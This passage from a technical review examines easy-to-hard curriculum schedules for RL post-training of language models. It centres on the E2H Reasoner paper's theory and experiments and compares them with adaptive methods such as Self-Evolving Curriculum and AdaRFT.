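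The Gaussian sampler also places neighboring groups one unit apart, regardless of how much they differ in difficulty. In Blocksworld, the step from one-move to two-move plans counts the same as the step from four-move to six-move plans.

None of these samplers adjusts to the model's results. If the model still fails most easy tasks at step 178, the Gaussian schedule with β = 0.5 moves on to harder ones anyway. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) makes this objection to E2H's approach. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest combining their schedules with adaptive methods.

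### Schedules in large training runs

Parashar and colleagues developed E2H Reasoner on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They describe earlier curricula for large models as simple switches from easy tasks to hard ones after a fixed number of iterations. That description roughly fits the curriculum in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but not the one in Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025).

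*Kimi k1.5* recommends starting with easier tasks, but the version it tests has no stage with only easy problems. The model trained on the full mix of problems until iteration 24 and on only hard problems after that. It ended up more accurate than a model trained on uniformly sampled problems throughout. But the curriculum run included more hard problems in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

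Moonshot combined this curriculum with a second rule, which samples each problem in proportion to 1 minus its success rate. A problem the model solves 20% of the time comes up eight times as often as one it solves 90% of the time. However, the rule gives the most weight to problems the model never solves, which provide no signal about what to change.

*Llama-Nemotron* describes a schedule much closer to E2H's Gaussian sampler, and it appeared a month before the first version of the E2H paper. The team trained a 253-billion-parameter model with GRPO on scientific reasoning. Before training, a 49-billion-parameter model from the same family answered each question eight times, and the team discarded questions with a pass rate of 0.75 or more. The training system then filled each batch from the remaining questions so that their pass rates followed a bell curve, whose center moved from high pass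 rates to low ones. If too few questions remained at the required pass rates, the system took others from the pass rates with the most questions left.

Unlike E2H, this method scores tasks by measured pass rate, so the difference between two tasks' scores reflects how much harder one is than the other, at least for the 49-billion-parameter model. *Llama-Nemotron* reports that the curriculum stabilized training and produced higher accuracy than training without it. The full reinforcement-learning run took about 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, which helps explain why comparisons at this scale are rare.

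Nvidia reused the method in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, tool use and other domains at once. Each batch contained a fixed share of tasks from each domain, and the target pass rate within each domain fell linearly during training. When progress leveled off, the team measured the pass rates again with the best checkpoint and built a new schedule from them. This partly addresses outdated difficulty estimates, although the schedule still runs without feedback between measurements. In a comparison using the same domain shares, learning was stable across domains with the curriculum, while random sampling biased the model toward easier tasks and kept it from learning the harder ones effectively.

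*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on another large Chinese model, describes a true two-stage curriculum. The first stage used problems of moderate difficulty. The second used only problems that the model failed in all 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. If the true pass rate is 1 in 512, all 16 rollouts in a group will be wrong 97% of the time, so the hardest of these problems would rarely contribute to an ordinary GRPO update. Even so, the run that switched to the very hard problems kept improving on AIME 2024, while a run that stayed with moderate ones leveled off. The moderate problems had evidently stopped helping, but no run mixed both kinds from the start, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether the moderate problems needed to come first.

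*GLM-4.5* also reports that raising the maximum answer length in stages worked less well than training at the full limit of 64,000 tokens from the start. The model had already learned to write answers that long during supervised training, and the shorter limits may have caused it to unlearn this.

### A bound on the final performance gap

The theory behind E2H Reasoner describes a learner that works through K tasks in order, with the target task last. Parashar and colleagues adapt an analysis of approximate policy iteration, a family of methods in which the learner alternates between two steps. It first estimates the value of each action, the reward it can expect after taking that action. It then changes its behavior to favor the actions with the highest estimates. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token.

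The first theorem limits how far the final model can fall short of the best possible one on the target task. The gap is at most the sum of four kinds of error: the part of the starting error that remains after training, mistakes in estimating the values of actions, error from the rule for updating behavior, and the mismatch between the intermediate tasks and the target. In symbols, with N updates per task, the gap G satisfies

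G ≤ Σ (k = 1 to K) [γᴺηₖ + 2γ(1 − γᴺ)δₖ/(1 − γ)² + 2γ/(b(1 − γ)²)] + Σ (k = 1 to K − 1) Dₖ.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In the first term, ηₖ is the learner's error on task k, and its contribution shrinks as N grows. The second term contains δₖ, the error in the value estimates. The third depends on b, which controls the size of the policy updates, and shrinks as b grows. (The paper writes T and β for N and b, but these are not the T and β of the samplers.)

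The last term, Dₖ, is the distance between the best action values for intermediate task k and those for the target task. It should be small if good choices in task k are also good in the target task, and large if task k rewards habits that fail later. Parashar and colleagues conclude that a smooth progression of tasks, with small values of Dₖ, can lead to a better final model.

However, the bound doesn't show that a curriculum reduces the gap. Each extra stage adds nonnegative terms to the right-hand side, while training on the target alone (K = 1) leaves a single bracket and no mismatch. A curriculum would have to reduce the errors on the final task enough to offset the added terms, and the theorem doesn't establish that it does. The mismatch terms are also unnecessary for the proof, since the worst-case error after the last stage already limits the gap and adding them only loosens the bound.

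It is also unclear what the mismatch would be for a language model. The model chooses each token from the text so far, which includes the puzzle. For a given puzzle, the best next token is the same whether the puzzle appears in an early or late stage. If the stages differ only in which puzzles they contain, every Dₖ is arguably zero.

### When would a curriculum save samples?

The second theorem estimates how many samples each stage needs. Ignoring logarithms and shared constants, the number grows with Lₖ²/εₖ², where εₖ is the error allowed at the end of stage k and Lₖ reflects how far the policy that produced the samples can differ from the policy being evaluated. Halving the allowed error therefore roughly quadruples the number of samples. Early stages need fewer samples if larger errors are allowed at the end of them.

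Parashar and colleagues then assume a regular pattern. With each step back from the target task, the permitted error grows by a factor e and Lₖ shrinks by a factor l. (This e is a ratio greater than 1, not the constant 2.718.) The second-to-last stage then needs at most 1/(el)² as many samples as the last one, the stage before that at most 1/(el)⁴, and so on. Finally, they assume that learning the target task directly takes m times as many samples as the last stage of the curriculum. The curriculum uses fewer samples in total if

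((el)^(2(1−K)) − 1)/(1 − (el)²) < m − 1.

The left-hand side is the combined cost of all the earlier stages, as a multiple of the cost of the last one. The paper offers K = 3, el = 1.4 and m = 1.8 as an example in which the condition holds. The earlier stages then cost 1/1.96 + 1/3.84 = 0.77, which is just below the limit of 0.80. In total, the curriculum needs 1.77 times the samples of its last stage, compared with 1.80 times for direct learning, a saving of only 1.6%. Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result:

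| Stages K | el | m | Cost of earlier stages | Limit, m − 1 | Estimated samples compared with direct learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.6% fewer |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 4.1% more |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 7.9% more |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5.7% more |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 26% fewer |

The experiments use four groups, and with four stages the paper's values of el and m no longer satisfy the condition. The sample count for the earlier stages is an upper estimate, so failing the condition does not prove that a curriculum needs more samples. But the comparison depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

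The most important of these is m, because a value above 1 already assumes that the earlier stages make the target task easier to learn. The theorem's sample formula does not support that assumption. With K = 1, the formula gives the number of samples needed to learn the target task directly, which is no higher than the number needed for the curriculum's last stage. The last stage has to meet a stricter error limit because all the stages share one error budget. By this formula, m would be at most 1.

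In practice, sparse rewards could make m far larger. But the sample formula has no term for how rarely the starting model succeeds, so it leaves out the main reason for using a curriculum. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which a curriculum would save samples, but doesn't show that real curricula meet it. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge this condition in their abstract, where they claim a saving only "when tasks are appropriately decomposed and conditioned".

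The paper also reports that its schedules are 2.5 to 3 times as sample-efficient as training on hard tasks alone. This comparison covers only hard samples, since every run used 12,800 samples in total. On Blocksworld, the Gaussian schedule used 3,580 hard samples and the cosine schedule used 3,200, compared with 12,800 for hard tasks alone. But balanced sampling also used 3,200, so by this measure it is as sample-efficient as the cosine schedule and more so than the Gaussian one.

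### How closely does the theory match the training?

The experiments use GRPO, which differs from the algorithm in the theorems in several ways. The theorems assume a critic, a component that learns to estimate the value of each action, which GRPO lacks. They also assume that the learner finishes each task before starting the next. The staged sampler, which Parashar and colleagues argue against, works this way, but the cosine and Gaussian samplers mix tasks gradually.

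GRPO also differs in its discount factor. It gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which corresponds to γ = 1, while the bound requires γ to be below 1 and becomes very loose as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 and with many updates, an error of 0.01 in the value estimates adds about 198 to the bound at each stage. The true gap can't exceed 1 when the only reward comes at the end of the answer and is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

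*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a setting closer to practice, in which a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receives rewards only for final outcomes. The task is artificial and requires the model to chain several reasoning steps. The paper proves that training converges and finds that an easy-to-hard progression can emerge without any schedule. When the training set covers a smooth range of difficulties, progress on easier tasks makes slightly harder ones learnable. If there are large gaps between difficulty levels, learning stalls for long periods and then jumps abruptly.

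This suggests that a schedule helps less when a random mix already contains closely spaced levels of difficulty, and that adding tasks of intermediate difficulty could matter more than the order of the existing ones. However, the analysis varies only the number of steps in a task, so the result may not carry over to collections of problems that differ in topic or required skills.

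## Does fading out easy tasks prevent overfitting?

Parashar and colleagues conclude that a weak model needs easy tasks to get started, and that "fading them out through appropriate scheduling is essential in preventing overfitting". Their results on one dataset, Blocksworld, are good evidence that easy tasks are needed. The evidence for fading is weaker, because on the same dataset a random mix that kept easy tasks until the last step beat four of the five schedules that faded them.

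The team trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. Each run used GRPO for 1,600 steps with 8 samples per step, or 12,800 in total. To save memory, the team used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A wrong answer in the correct format earned partial reward. Each run took 16 to 18 hours on at most three A100 GPUs. The scores are averages over three random seeds, with no measure of how much they varied between seeds, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller gaps are noise.

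### Are easy tasks needed at all?

The first experiment varied which difficulty groups the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on, sampling at random from the groups included. The scores are percentages of test tasks solved.

| Groups in training | Blocksworld trivial | Blocksworld easy | Blocksworld medium | Blocksworld hard | Countdown hard | MATH hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
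| Medium and hard | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 42.5 |
| Easy, medium and hard | 0.0 | 55.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 42.5 |
| All four | 98.0 | 100 | 83.3 | 21.1 | 18.1 | 46.3 |

On Blocksworld, the model learned six-step plans only when training included one-step plans, which require choosing one correct action out of four. Before training, it solved 4% of the one-step puzzles and none of the longer ones, so without the one-step puzzles it would have had almost no way to earn a reward for a correct answer (the sparse-reward problem).

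The results on Countdown were different. The untrained model solved only 0.1% of the five-number puzzles, but training on those puzzles alone raised its score to 18.1%, the same as training on all four groups. Even a tiny starting pass rate was apparently enough for the model to learn. Easy problems helped on MATH, but the untrained model already solved 17.6% of the hard group there, so a lack of rewards is probably not the reason. Training on Level 5 alone lowered the model's Level 5 score from 8.2% to 3.7%.

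### What happened when easy tasks faded

The second experiment compared schedules on the same model. "Fast", "middle" and "slow" below refer to the three Gaussian settings, with β at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The fast setting leaves the easy groups soonest and mixes neighboring groups the most.

| Schedule | Blocksworld hard | Blocksworld OOD | Countdown hard | Countdown OOD | MATH hard | MATH OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
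| Untrained model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Random mix | 26.3 | 5.3 | 18.1 | 9.2 | 46.3 | 25.7 |
| Staged | 5.8 | 0.7 | 31.5 | 12.6 | 46.7 | 25.6 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Gaussian, fast | 32.9 | 7.3 | 18.9 | 7.3 | 47.9 | 26.5 |
| Gaussian, middle | 10.5 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 27.6 |
| Gaussian, slow | 2.0 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 46.7 | 26.3 |

On Blocksworld, the random mix solved 26.3% of the hard puzzles and the cosine schedule solved none, even though both used 3,200 samples from each group and differed only in timing. Parashar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The cosine schedule draws mostly trivial and easy tasks for the first half of training, and they argue that the model settles into patterns that don't work on longer plans. The fast Gaussian schedule moves on to harder tasks before this can happen.

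However, the cosine schedule does fade out easy tasks. By the end of training it draws no trivial tasks, while they still make up 25% of the random mix. If easy tasks late in training caused overfitting, the random mix should have overfit the most. The results fit the narrower claim that a schedule shouldn't spend long on easy tasks before introducing hard ones.

By the published formula, the fast Gaussian schedule draws only about 200 trivial samples out of 12,800, yet the model trained on it still solved 98% of the trivial puzzles. About 43% of the schedule's samples are hard, compared with 25% in the random mix, so its advantage on hard puzzles could come from the larger share of hard tasks rather than their order. Testing a random mix with the same overall proportions would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

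On Countdown, the staged schedule scored highest on hard puzzles and the middle Gaussian scored highest on OOD puzzles. The cosine schedule scored slightly below the random mix on both. On MATH, cosine scored highest on OOD problems. Parashar and colleagues explain that the model could already solve some MATH problems at every level, so a slow transition did no harm. This is plausible, but all six training methods scored within 3 points of each other on both MATH columns.

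The larger Qwen model shows the same narrow spread on MATH, with hard-group scores from 56.6% to 58.9% across the schedules. Llama's hard-group score varied more. The random mix lowered it from 24.1% to 22.0%, while the Gaussian and cosine schedules raised it to 32.3% and 34.3%. This is the best evidence for scheduling on MATH, but it comes from one model.

GSM8K and AQuA, the two datasets grouped by measured error rate, give mixed results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

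| Schedule | GSM8K average | AQuA average | AQuA hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67.7 | 40.9 | 2.6 |
| Random mix | 77.1 | 63.3 | 21.0 |
| Staged | 78.6 | 58.6 | 18.4 |
| Gaussian, best setting | 78.7 | 66.1 | 34.2 |
| Cosine | 75.7 | 62.5 | 26.3 |

The AQuA hard group improved by a substantial 13 points over the random mix. The 1.6-point gain on GSM8K is not substantial, because changing the number of difficulty groups moved the cosine score on GSM8K by more than that. The score was 79.1% with three groups, 75.7% with four and 76.1% with five.

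### Overfitting is different from forgetting

A model that overfits to easy tasks should score high on them and low on hard ones, and the remedy is to train less on easy tasks. If the model is instead forgetting easy tasks, its scores on them should be low, and some of them need to stay in training. Fading out easy tasks to prevent overfitting therefore risks causing forgetting.

Both patterns appear in the scores. After staged or cosine training on Blocksworld, Llama solved every one-step puzzle and none of the longer ones. A model that always answers with a one-step plan would get the same scores. When trained on the random mix, Llama solved all of the two-step puzzles and 94.1% of the four-step ones.

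Models trained in stages on Countdown seem to have forgotten the easy puzzles. They trained on two-number puzzles first, but at the end of training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 57.7% of them, the larger Qwen model 39.0% and Llama 17.2%. With the random mix, all three solved at least 96%. Confirming that they forgot would require each model's score at the end of the first stage, but the published scores are all from the end of training. Still, the models very likely learned to combine two numbers at first, since they trained on nothing else for a whole stage.

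The smaller Qwen model forgot many of the two-number puzzles under the staged schedule, yet it scored higher on five-number puzzles than it did under any other schedule. This counts against Parashar and colleagues' argument that forgetting undermines a model's ability to generalize.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, argue that no curriculum can remove forgetting completely. In their analysis, each task t has a loss of (Lₜ/2)‖θ − θₜ*‖², where θ stands for the model's parameters, θₜ* for the best parameters for that task and Lₜ for how steeply the loss rises away from them. After T tasks in sequence, the parameters are close to θ_T*, the best ones for the last task. The average remaining loss is then about

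(1/T) Σₜ (Lₜ/2)‖θ_T* − θₜ*‖²,

which is above zero whenever the tasks have different best parameters. Yang and colleagues also argue that a curriculum speeds up training only because the easier tasks have different best parameters from the target, so the speed and the forgetting come together.

The conclusion follows from the assumption that no single set of parameters is best for every task. A language model reads the puzzle before answering, so the same parameters can produce a short plan for one puzzle and a long plan for another. After fast Gaussian training, the larger Qwen model solved 100% of the trivial and easy Blocksworld puzzles and 96.4% of the medium ones, which leaves little room for forgetting. The analysis covers tasks trained in strict sequence, as in the staged schedule, not gradual mixtures. Its measure of forgetting is the loss left at the end, so a task the model never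 learned would count as forgotten.

Yang and colleagues' remedy changes the training objective rather than the curriculum. It penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, and loosens the penalty as the tasks get harder. They report that this reduced forgetting by an average of 162% across three models and three mathematics benchmarks. A reduction of more than 100% means that accuracy on easier tasks rose after training on harder ones.

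### Could the learning rate explain the results?

High scores on easy tasks and low scores on hard ones can result from too little effective training on the hard tasks, so they don't prove overfitting.

GRPO itself limits how much a model can overfit to tasks it has mastered, because a puzzle it solves on every attempt adds nothing to the update. Extra trivial puzzles mostly waste training steps. Overfitting could still be a problem if the model has already learned to answer so briefly that it rarely produces a long answer, and so never earns a reward for one.

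Wasted steps were especially harmful in these experiments because the learning rate, which scales every update, fell along a cosine curve during training. If it fell to zero, as is usual with this setting, it was down to 15% of its starting value by step 1,200, and the last quarter of training made up only 2.5% of the learning rate summed over all steps. Schedules that save the hard tasks until the end therefore train on them with very small updates.

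The effect can be calculated from the published formulas. For each schedule, the table below compares the share of samples that are hard with the share of the total learning rate that falls on them. It also lists scores on hard Blocksworld puzzles. The shares for staged training assume four equal stages.

| Schedule | Hard share of samples | Hard share of total learning rate | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
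|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fast | 43% | 29% | 32.9 | 53.3 | 44.1 |
| Random mix | 25% | 25% | 26.3 | 38.8 | 38.9 |
| Cosine | 25% | 12.5% | 0.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian, middle | 30% | 9% | 10.5 | 32.9 | 26.3 |
| Staged | 25% | 2.5% | 5.8 | 42.1 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian, slow | 22% | 2% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 21.1 |

In all three models, the three Gaussian settings and the random mix rank in the same order by score as by hard tasks' share of the total learning rate. The middle Gaussian setting draws more hard samples than the random mix but scores lower in every model, which the learning-rate share would explain but the sample counts would not. The cosine schedule and the random mix also differ in more than task order, because hard tasks get the same number of samples in both but half as much of the total learning rate under the cosine schedule.

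The learning rate can't be the whole explanation. The cosine schedule gives hard tasks more of the learning rate than the middle Gaussian does, yet two of the three models failed completely with cosine, while the third scored 52.0%. That model, the larger Qwen, was the only one that solved any two-step puzzles before training (6.7%), so at first the other two could earn rewards for correct answers almost only on one-step plans. This supports a version of the overfitting account in which a long run of trivial tasks does harm when the model earns no rewards at the next level that would correct the habits it learned. Repeating the experiment with a constant learning rate would show how much of the gap remains.

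### When direct training works better

For the larger Qwen model, the best way to learn hard Blocksworld puzzles was to train on nothing else:

| Training of Qwen 3B | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles only | 50.0 | 42.2 | 86.9 | 72.4 | 48.3 |
| Gaussian, fast | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 53.3 | 23.2 |

The model trained only on hard puzzles scored 19 points higher than the E2H model on six-step plans and twice as high on eight-step plans, which neither model had practised. The untrained model solved 1% of the hard puzzles, so about one in 13 groups of eight rollouts would have contained a success, which was evidently enough to start learning. Parashar and colleagues say the hard-only model's low scores on trivial and easy puzzles show that it lacks basic understanding. But it did far better than the E2H model on the longest plans, so it may have learned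 to write long plans even when a short one was needed. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs it to solve puzzles at all difficulty levels or only the hardest ones.

This result also weakens the paper's claim that curricula are more sample-efficient, since the hard-only run reached a higher score with the same total number of samples. But on Countdown, the same model scored 27.7% on hard puzzles after hard-only training, compared with 43.5% after training with the Gaussian schedule.

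Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, also beat E2H on Blocksworld. It brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 55.3% on hard puzzles and 16.5% on OOD ones, compared with 32.9% and 7.3% for the best E2H schedule. On Countdown, supervised fine-tuning reached only 4.6% on hard puzzles and solved no OOD ones. Parashar and colleagues suggest that Blocksworld suits imitation because its training and test puzzles are so similar. Unlike RLVR, supervised fine-tuning needs a correct solution for every training puzzle.

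### How reliable are the scores?

The main results for the Gaussian schedule use the best of its three settings, while the random mix was tried only once. On hard Blocksworld puzzles, the larger Qwen model scored 53.3%, 32.9% or 3.9% depending on the setting. The fast setting was best there for all three models, so its advantage on those puzzles is probably not luck. For the smaller Qwen model, however, the fast setting was about level with the random mix on hard Countdown puzzles and below it on AQuA (61.4% against 63.3%). Someone with a new dataset would have to try several settings or risk doing worse than the random mix.

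Some of the published numbers also contradict each other:

- The random mix for the smaller Qwen model scores 21.1% on hard Blocksworld puzzles in one place and 26.3% in another. The fast Gaussian's lead is therefore either 11.8 or 6.6 points.
- For the larger Qwen model on hard Countdown puzzles, the random mix scores either 41.7% or 23.6%. The higher figure belongs to a row of five scores that also appears under the middle Gaussian setting, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.
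- The best Gaussian score in that same comparison is either 43.5% or 60.7%. An adaptive baseline, the Self-Evolving Curriculum of Chen and colleagues, scores 56.8%, so the winner depends on which figure is right.
- One appendix row for Llama with the cosine schedule repeats all 15 scores of the smaller Qwen model. Llama's complete failure on longer Blocksworld plans comes from the main results.

These discrepancies don't change the Blocksworld ranking, but the Countdown results for the larger Qwen model are too inconsistent to show how much the schedule helped.

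### Combining E2H with DAPO

A schedule can be combined with an online filter. The schedule sets the difficulty level, and the filter removes tasks that turn out to be too easy or too hard. Parashar and colleagues combined E2H with DAPO, whose dynamic sampling drops groups in which every response has the same outcome. They report additional gains and call the methods complementary. Fewer batches had zero advantage with either the cosine or the Gaussian schedule than with DAPO alone.

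That reduction is useful mainly because it wastes fewer rollouts. *DAPO* would replace the uniform groups anyway, so the reduction doesn't show that the model learns more from each remaining group. *DAPO*'s filter also stops training on any task the model always solves, whatever the schedule. If overfitting came mainly from too many mastered tasks, *DAPO* should prevent much of it without a curriculum.

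### Later tests of fading

In their *CS224R Final Report*, Stanford students De Germay and Gontier (2026) reimplemented both E2H schedules on Countdown with a smaller model, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The model first learned from worked solutions, then trained for 200 steps on puzzles with two to four numbers. They tested OOD performance on five-number puzzles.

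| Schedule | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers | Average | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.9 | 38.3 | 13.9 | 22.7 | 0.9 |
| Random mix | 99.6 | 71.4 | 31.9 | 67.6 | 2.0 |
| Cosine | 96.5 | 75.1 | 30.7 | 67.5 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian, middle | 94.3 | 76.0 | 29.4 | 66.5 | 2.0 |

Neither schedule beat the random mix on average. Cosine did best on the OOD puzzles, but in the original Countdown experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model it had the lowest OOD score of any schedule. With one seed and only 50 test puzzles per level, the small differences mean little. The random mix also had an easier test here than in Blocksworld, because the model already solved 13.9% of the hardest training puzzles at the start. De Germay and Gontier attribute the difference to model size, arguing that a 0.5-billion-parameter model has too little unused ability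 on hard puzzles for a curriculum to bring out.

They also checked for overfitting by counting how often the model answered five-number puzzles with an equation that used five numbers, as any correct answer must. By the end of training, the rate had fallen to 1.4% under their own adaptive curriculum, compared with 14.2% under the random mix. The adaptive curriculum's OOD accuracy had peaked around step 160 and then collapsed. The model had overfitted to the lengths it saw in training, including the hardest ones, so fading out the easy puzzles would not have prevented it. A similar count of plan lengths on Blocksworld would show whether the models that failed after cosine training were stuck on short plans.

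*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared task orderings on four kinds of logical reasoning and found that uniform mixing was the stronger default overall. Training in three easy-to-hard blocks did no better than uniform mixing, and using many blocks did no better than using three. Replaying earlier tasks during later blocks helped the model on easier problems, as one would expect if fading had caused some forgetting. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) also found no robust advantage for difficulty-based ordering over random sampling.

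*When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) provides more favorable evidence. It keeps E2H's Gaussian sampler but adjusts the sampler's speed and width during training according to the pass rate at each difficulty level. On Countdown, with four seeds and equal numbers of rollouts, this version had higher average accuracy than both plain GRPO and a fixed easy-to-hard schedule.

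## Can the trainer pick the difficulty as the model learns?

An adaptive curriculum responds to the model's results, unlike a fixed schedule. Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), which Chen and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, does this with almost no extra computation because it reuses the advantages that GRPO already calculates.

### How Self-Evolving Curriculum works

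SEC treats the choice of difficulty as a bandit problem. Each difficulty level is an "arm", one of the options the bandit can pick, and has a score Q that estimates how much the model can currently learn from it. Every training step has four parts:

1. The trainer turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Level c gets a share proportional to exp(Q(c)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the scores affect the choice.
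2. For each place in the batch, the trainer draws a level and then a random problem from that level.
3. The model attempts each problem 8 times, and GRPO updates the model as usual.
4. For each level in the batch, the trainer averages the absolute advantages to get r(c) and updates the level's score to αr(c) + (1 − α)Q(c).

The score is a moving average, and with α = 0.5 the latest batch makes up half of it. SEC favors levels where the model succeeds about half the time, because the absolute advantage peaks at a pass rate of 0.5.

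The table shows three updates with invented values of r for an easy, a medium and a hard level. All scores start at 0, and α is 0.5.

| Step | r (easy, medium, hard) | New scores | Next batch, τ = 1.0 | Next batch, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.350, 0.250, 0.050 | 38%, 34%, 28% | 55%, 33%, 12% |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.14 | 0.475, 0.425, 0.095 | 38%, 36%, 26% | 52%, 40%, 8% |
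| 3 | 0.40, 0.75, 0.20 | 0.438, 0.588, 0.148 | 34%, 40%, 26% | 30%, 63%, 7% |

At step 3, the model solves most of the easy problems, so their advantages shrink. The medium level's score rises to 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.425 = 0.588, and medium problems become the most common in the next batch without a preset schedule.

The temperature strongly affects how far SEC departs from a random mix. Chen and colleagues used τ = 1.0 for all the main runs of their 3-billion-parameter model, which adjusts the mix only mildly. GRPO's mean absolute advantage can't exceed 1, so with three levels at this temperature, no level's share can rise above 58% or fall below 15%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they chose a separate value for each task, from 0.2 to 1.0.

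### Results with 3 and 7 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, Zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about who lives in which house), ARC-1D (finding the rule that turns one row of numbers into another) and MATH. For each of the three puzzle tasks, the models trained on the three easiest levels, and the hardest level was the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. In the table, "Ordered" means training on the levels strictly from easiest to hardest. Scores are percentages.

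| Test | Random, 3B | Ordered, 3B | SEC, 3B | Random, 7B | Ordered, 7B | SEC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, trained levels | 85.9 | 55.1 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 87.2 |
| Countdown, OOD | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra, OOD | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D, OOD | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
| MATH500 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
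| AMC 2022–23 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| AIME24 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

The smaller model did best with SEC on all three OOD puzzle tests. For the larger model, the random mix scored slightly higher on Countdown and ARC-1D. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already learn from hard problems and so needs less guidance. That is plausible, but each OOD test has only 200 problems, so a score has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The larger model's differences of one or two points are therefore weak evidence for either method.

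The large percentage gains on AIME24 come from only a few more correct answers. The test has 30 problems, and each model answered each problem 8 times. At 3 billion parameters, SEC produced 24 correct answers out of 240, compared with 18 for the random mix. At 7 billion, the counts were 42 and 33. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favors lucky results, especially on a small test.

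In a separate Countdown experiment, a model trained on puzzles ordered from hard to easy, the reverse of the usual order, did poorly on the test set and barely generalized to the harder out-of-distribution puzzles. A random mix did much better. A bad order can therefore seriously hurt performance, but the experiment doesn't show that a good order beats random mixing, since a random mix also avoids starting with only hard problems and ending with only easy ones.

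SEC may be more useful for balancing different subjects. Chen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, Zebra and ARC-1D together, with one arm for each of the nine combinations of task and level. SEC raised OOD accuracy over a random mix from 25.4% to 31.2% on Zebra and from 25.1% to 32.7% on ARC-1D. On Countdown the gain was only one point, from 41.8% to 42.8%, but the random run's accuracy collapsed partway through training while SEC's stayed stable. The reported scores come from the best checkpoint, which probably hides most of that collapse. SEC's advantage could therefore be larger for someone who can't test every checkpoint.

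SEC also raised out-of-distribution accuracy on Countdown with two other algorithms, from 15.9% to 22.4% with PPO and from 46.5% to 49.4% with RLOO.

### Moving a target difficulty

AdaRFT, the method that Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, propose, works more like a thermostat than a bandit. Every problem has a fixed difficulty score from 0 to 100, and the trainer keeps a target difficulty T. Each batch contains the 1,024 problems whose scores are closest to T. After the batch, the target moves according to the average reward R:

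T_new = clip(T + η · tanh(α(R − β)), d_min, d_max).

Here β is the desired success rate, η sets the largest possible move, and α sets the sensitivity to small differences. The clip keeps the target within the range of scores in the dataset. Shi and colleagues use β = 0.5, η = 50 and α = 2, and start at T = 0.

Suppose the model solves 80% of the first batch. Then tanh(2 × 0.3) is about 0.54, and the target rises from 0 to 27. If the model solves 60% of the next batch, the target rises by 10 to 37. If it then solves only 45%, the target falls to 32.

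Shi and colleagues tested AdaRFT with PPO on three sets of 10,000 competition problems: one mostly difficult, one mostly easy and one evenly spread. The results below are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks after 100 steps. The fixed schedule uses the same difficulty scores as AdaRFT but raises the target difficulty by an equal amount at each step. The filter removes problems that the model solved at most 10% or at least 90% of the time before training.

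| Model and training set | Plain PPO | PPO with filter | Fixed schedule | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mostly difficult | 37.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| 1.5B, evenly spread | 37.2 | 37.9 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| 1.5B, mostly easy | 38.5 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| 7B, mostly difficult | 44.2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
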